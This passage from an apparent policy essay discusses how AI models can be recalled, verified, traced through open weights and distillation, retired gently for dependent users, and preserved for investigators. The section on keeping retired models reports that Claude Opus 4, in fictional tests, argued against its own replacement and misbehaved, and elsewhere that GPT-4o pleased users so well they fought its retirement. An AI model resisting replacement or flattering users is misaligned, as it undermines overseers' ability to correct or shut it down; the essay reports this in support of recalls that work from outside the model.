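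The last step is to verify the recall. On its own servers, the developer can confirm that no requests reach the recalled version, which is better than a Level A check. It can't see whether deployers have warned their customers, so it has to ask the deployers. Suppose it has 2,000 deployers and 5% of them ignored the notice. A Level D check would contact 40, and there is about a 13% chance that all 40 would have acted on the notice and the check would miss the problem. A Level C check would contact 200 and would almost certainly find some that hadn't. The outside evaluator should also repeat the deletion test on the public product, in case the fault came from something other than the new version.

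Even drug companies can't always complete this step. FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness* says a company may be unable to check the result itself, for example when a recall extends to individual consumers.

### Open weights and other copies

All of this assumes that the developer controls the model. If it has published the weights, it can take down its own download page and ask sites such as Hugging Face to delete their copies and cloud companies to stop running the model. In the EU's terms, that is a withdrawal. The developer can't carry out a recall, because it has no way to disable the copies on other people's computers.

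The developer of an open model also can't find out who has every copy, because many run on private hardware. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) counted more than 100,000 modified versions of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's open model family, on Hugging Face alone. Contacting even 10% of their makers would mean sending 10,000 messages, and would miss anyone who modified the model privately.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second House committee considered how hard it would be to remove Chinese models from American companies. Their report, published on 20 November, covers Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees warned removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

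The committees' chairmen explain in their foreword that the years and the billions refer to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace. They fear that AI will follow the same pattern. They write that replacing models adapted from a Chinese original "can take months of work", and that tracing these models is far harder than finding a piece of equipment.

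The two timescales are compatible. A company that knows which model it uses could probably replace it in months, without removing any hardware. Clearing a model out of a whole economy could take years, mainly because many companies don't know that a product they bought contains it. The chairmen want to discourage the use of Chinese models, so they have a reason to stress the difficulty, but the same problem would arise with a faulty American open model.

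The report recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside each product, which would help with any recall. Drug companies already have to keep distribution records, and without them the FDA's levels of checking would mean little. A hospital could use the list to find out within an hour whether a recall notice applied to its software, though the list itself wouldn't disable anything.

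Models trained on another model's answers are even harder to trace. The committees say that major Chinese developers used fake accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If one of those American models had a fault, a model trained on its answers might have learned the fault too, and switching off the original would not fix it. The original developer has no list of such models, and whoever trained one in secret won't disclose it. The best the original developer can do is publish the fault and a way to test for it, so other developers can check their own models.

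### People who depend on the old model

GPT-4o also shows what sudden removal can do to users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model in the days before it disappeared. As with the FDA's warning about stopping a medicine, removal could leave vulnerable people worse off if it drives them to a home-made copy, which has none of OpenAI's monitoring and may have weaker safeguards.

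VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* relays the opposite view, that the campaign to save GPT-4o was itself evidence of a problem, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they fought its retirement. Both views can be true, since a person's attachment to a chatbot may be a good reason to end the relationship, but to do so gradually.

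ChatGPT's users had 15 days' notice of the February removal, while programmers have had three months' notice of theirs, so the people most likely to be distressed got the least time. There is little excuse for that, because a commercial retirement is never urgent. In a recall, the developer has to weigh the harm of a sudden loss against the harm of another week's use. If a companion chatbot is merely too agreeable, the developer could change its standing instructions at once and replace the model over a month. If it encourages suicide, the developer has to stop the model immediately and put the people who relied on it in touch with human help.

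### Whether a warning is enough

A developer may prefer to publish a warning and leave the model available. Some evidence on how well that works comes from cancer medicine. Catherine Hwang and colleagues studied three drugs that had lost accelerated approval for particular cancers after failed trials. All three stayed on sale for other diseases, so doctors could still legally prescribe them for those cancers. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) gives these changes in monthly use per million patients.

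| Drug and cancer | Before the bad news | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Idelalisib, follicular lymphoma | Up 52 | Down 63 |
| Romidepsin, peripheral T-cell lymphoma | Up 86 | Down 344 |
| Atezolizumab, breast cancer | Up 16 | Down 28 |

Hwang and her colleagues conclude that doctors responded quickly to the failed trials. But Craven measures the falls in use from the loss of approval, which came 1 to 47 months after the trial results, so it isn't clear how much of the falls was due to the results alone. Insurers may also have stopped paying for the drugs. The study covered only patients with commercial insurance and couldn't separate the effects of the regulators' actions from those of other events.

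Doctors didn't always stop using the drugs entirely. For romidepsin there was a reasonable explanation, since some patients with certain subtypes of the disease seemed to benefit. In the earlier study of five advanced cancers, doctors also used the failed drugs less but didn't stop.

A warning can change behaviour a good deal even when nobody bans the product, but the doctors in these studies had advantages that most users of AI lack. They could read a trial report, they often had another treatment to offer, and an insurer might refuse to pay if they ignored the news. A large deployer with its own engineers is in a similar position, but someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may never see the warning. A developer could copy the insurers by switching off a suspect feature for everyone and restoring it only for customers who ask for it and confirm that they have read about the fault. A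 warning alone is suitable for faults that users can recognise and avoid.

### Keeping retired models for investigators

Taking a model out of use doesn't require deleting it. Anthropic promised in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every model it has released or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies.

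Some of Anthropic's reasons concern the models themselves. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, and it misbehaved when it had no acceptable way to object. Anthropic hopes that models will resist less if retirement isn't permanent. It also thinks, more speculatively, that a model's own preferences might matter morally, so it interviews models before retiring them. The test results alone are a reason to design a recall that works from outside the model, so that an agent isn't in charge of shutting itself down.

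Keeping a retired model's weights also helps when someone reports a harm late. Investigations can easily outlast a model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it, and the lawsuits over GPT-4o have already taken longer than that. An investigator who has the old weights can rerun a reported failure, or test whether a fault found in a new model was already present in the previous one. If the weights are gone, the logs are the only evidence. American rules similarly require drug companies to keep a sample of each batch, generally until a year after its expiry date, so that someone can analyse it if patients fall ill.

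The developer should store the rest of the model's set-up along with its weights. For a GPT-4o conversation on the afternoon of Sunday 27 April 2025, that would include the system prompt that OpenAI replaced that night. Storing a model costs little compared with keeping it in service, and Anthropic says the cost of public access rises roughly in line with the number of models it offers.

A company can promise to store a model without promising to let anyone examine it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model retires. The company has made one exception so far, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026 but kept available to paying users, and to programmers on request, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It chose that model largely because people liked it, and hasn't promised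 to do the same for others.

The developer could keep a model recalled as dangerous on a secure system and let approved evaluators run it there, but should not give the public access. After a rushed launch, the developer should store the checkpoint that testers examined as well as every version it released, so that investigators can check whether the fault was already there during testing. It should keep them at least until the missing tests are complete and any investigations or lawsuits have ended.
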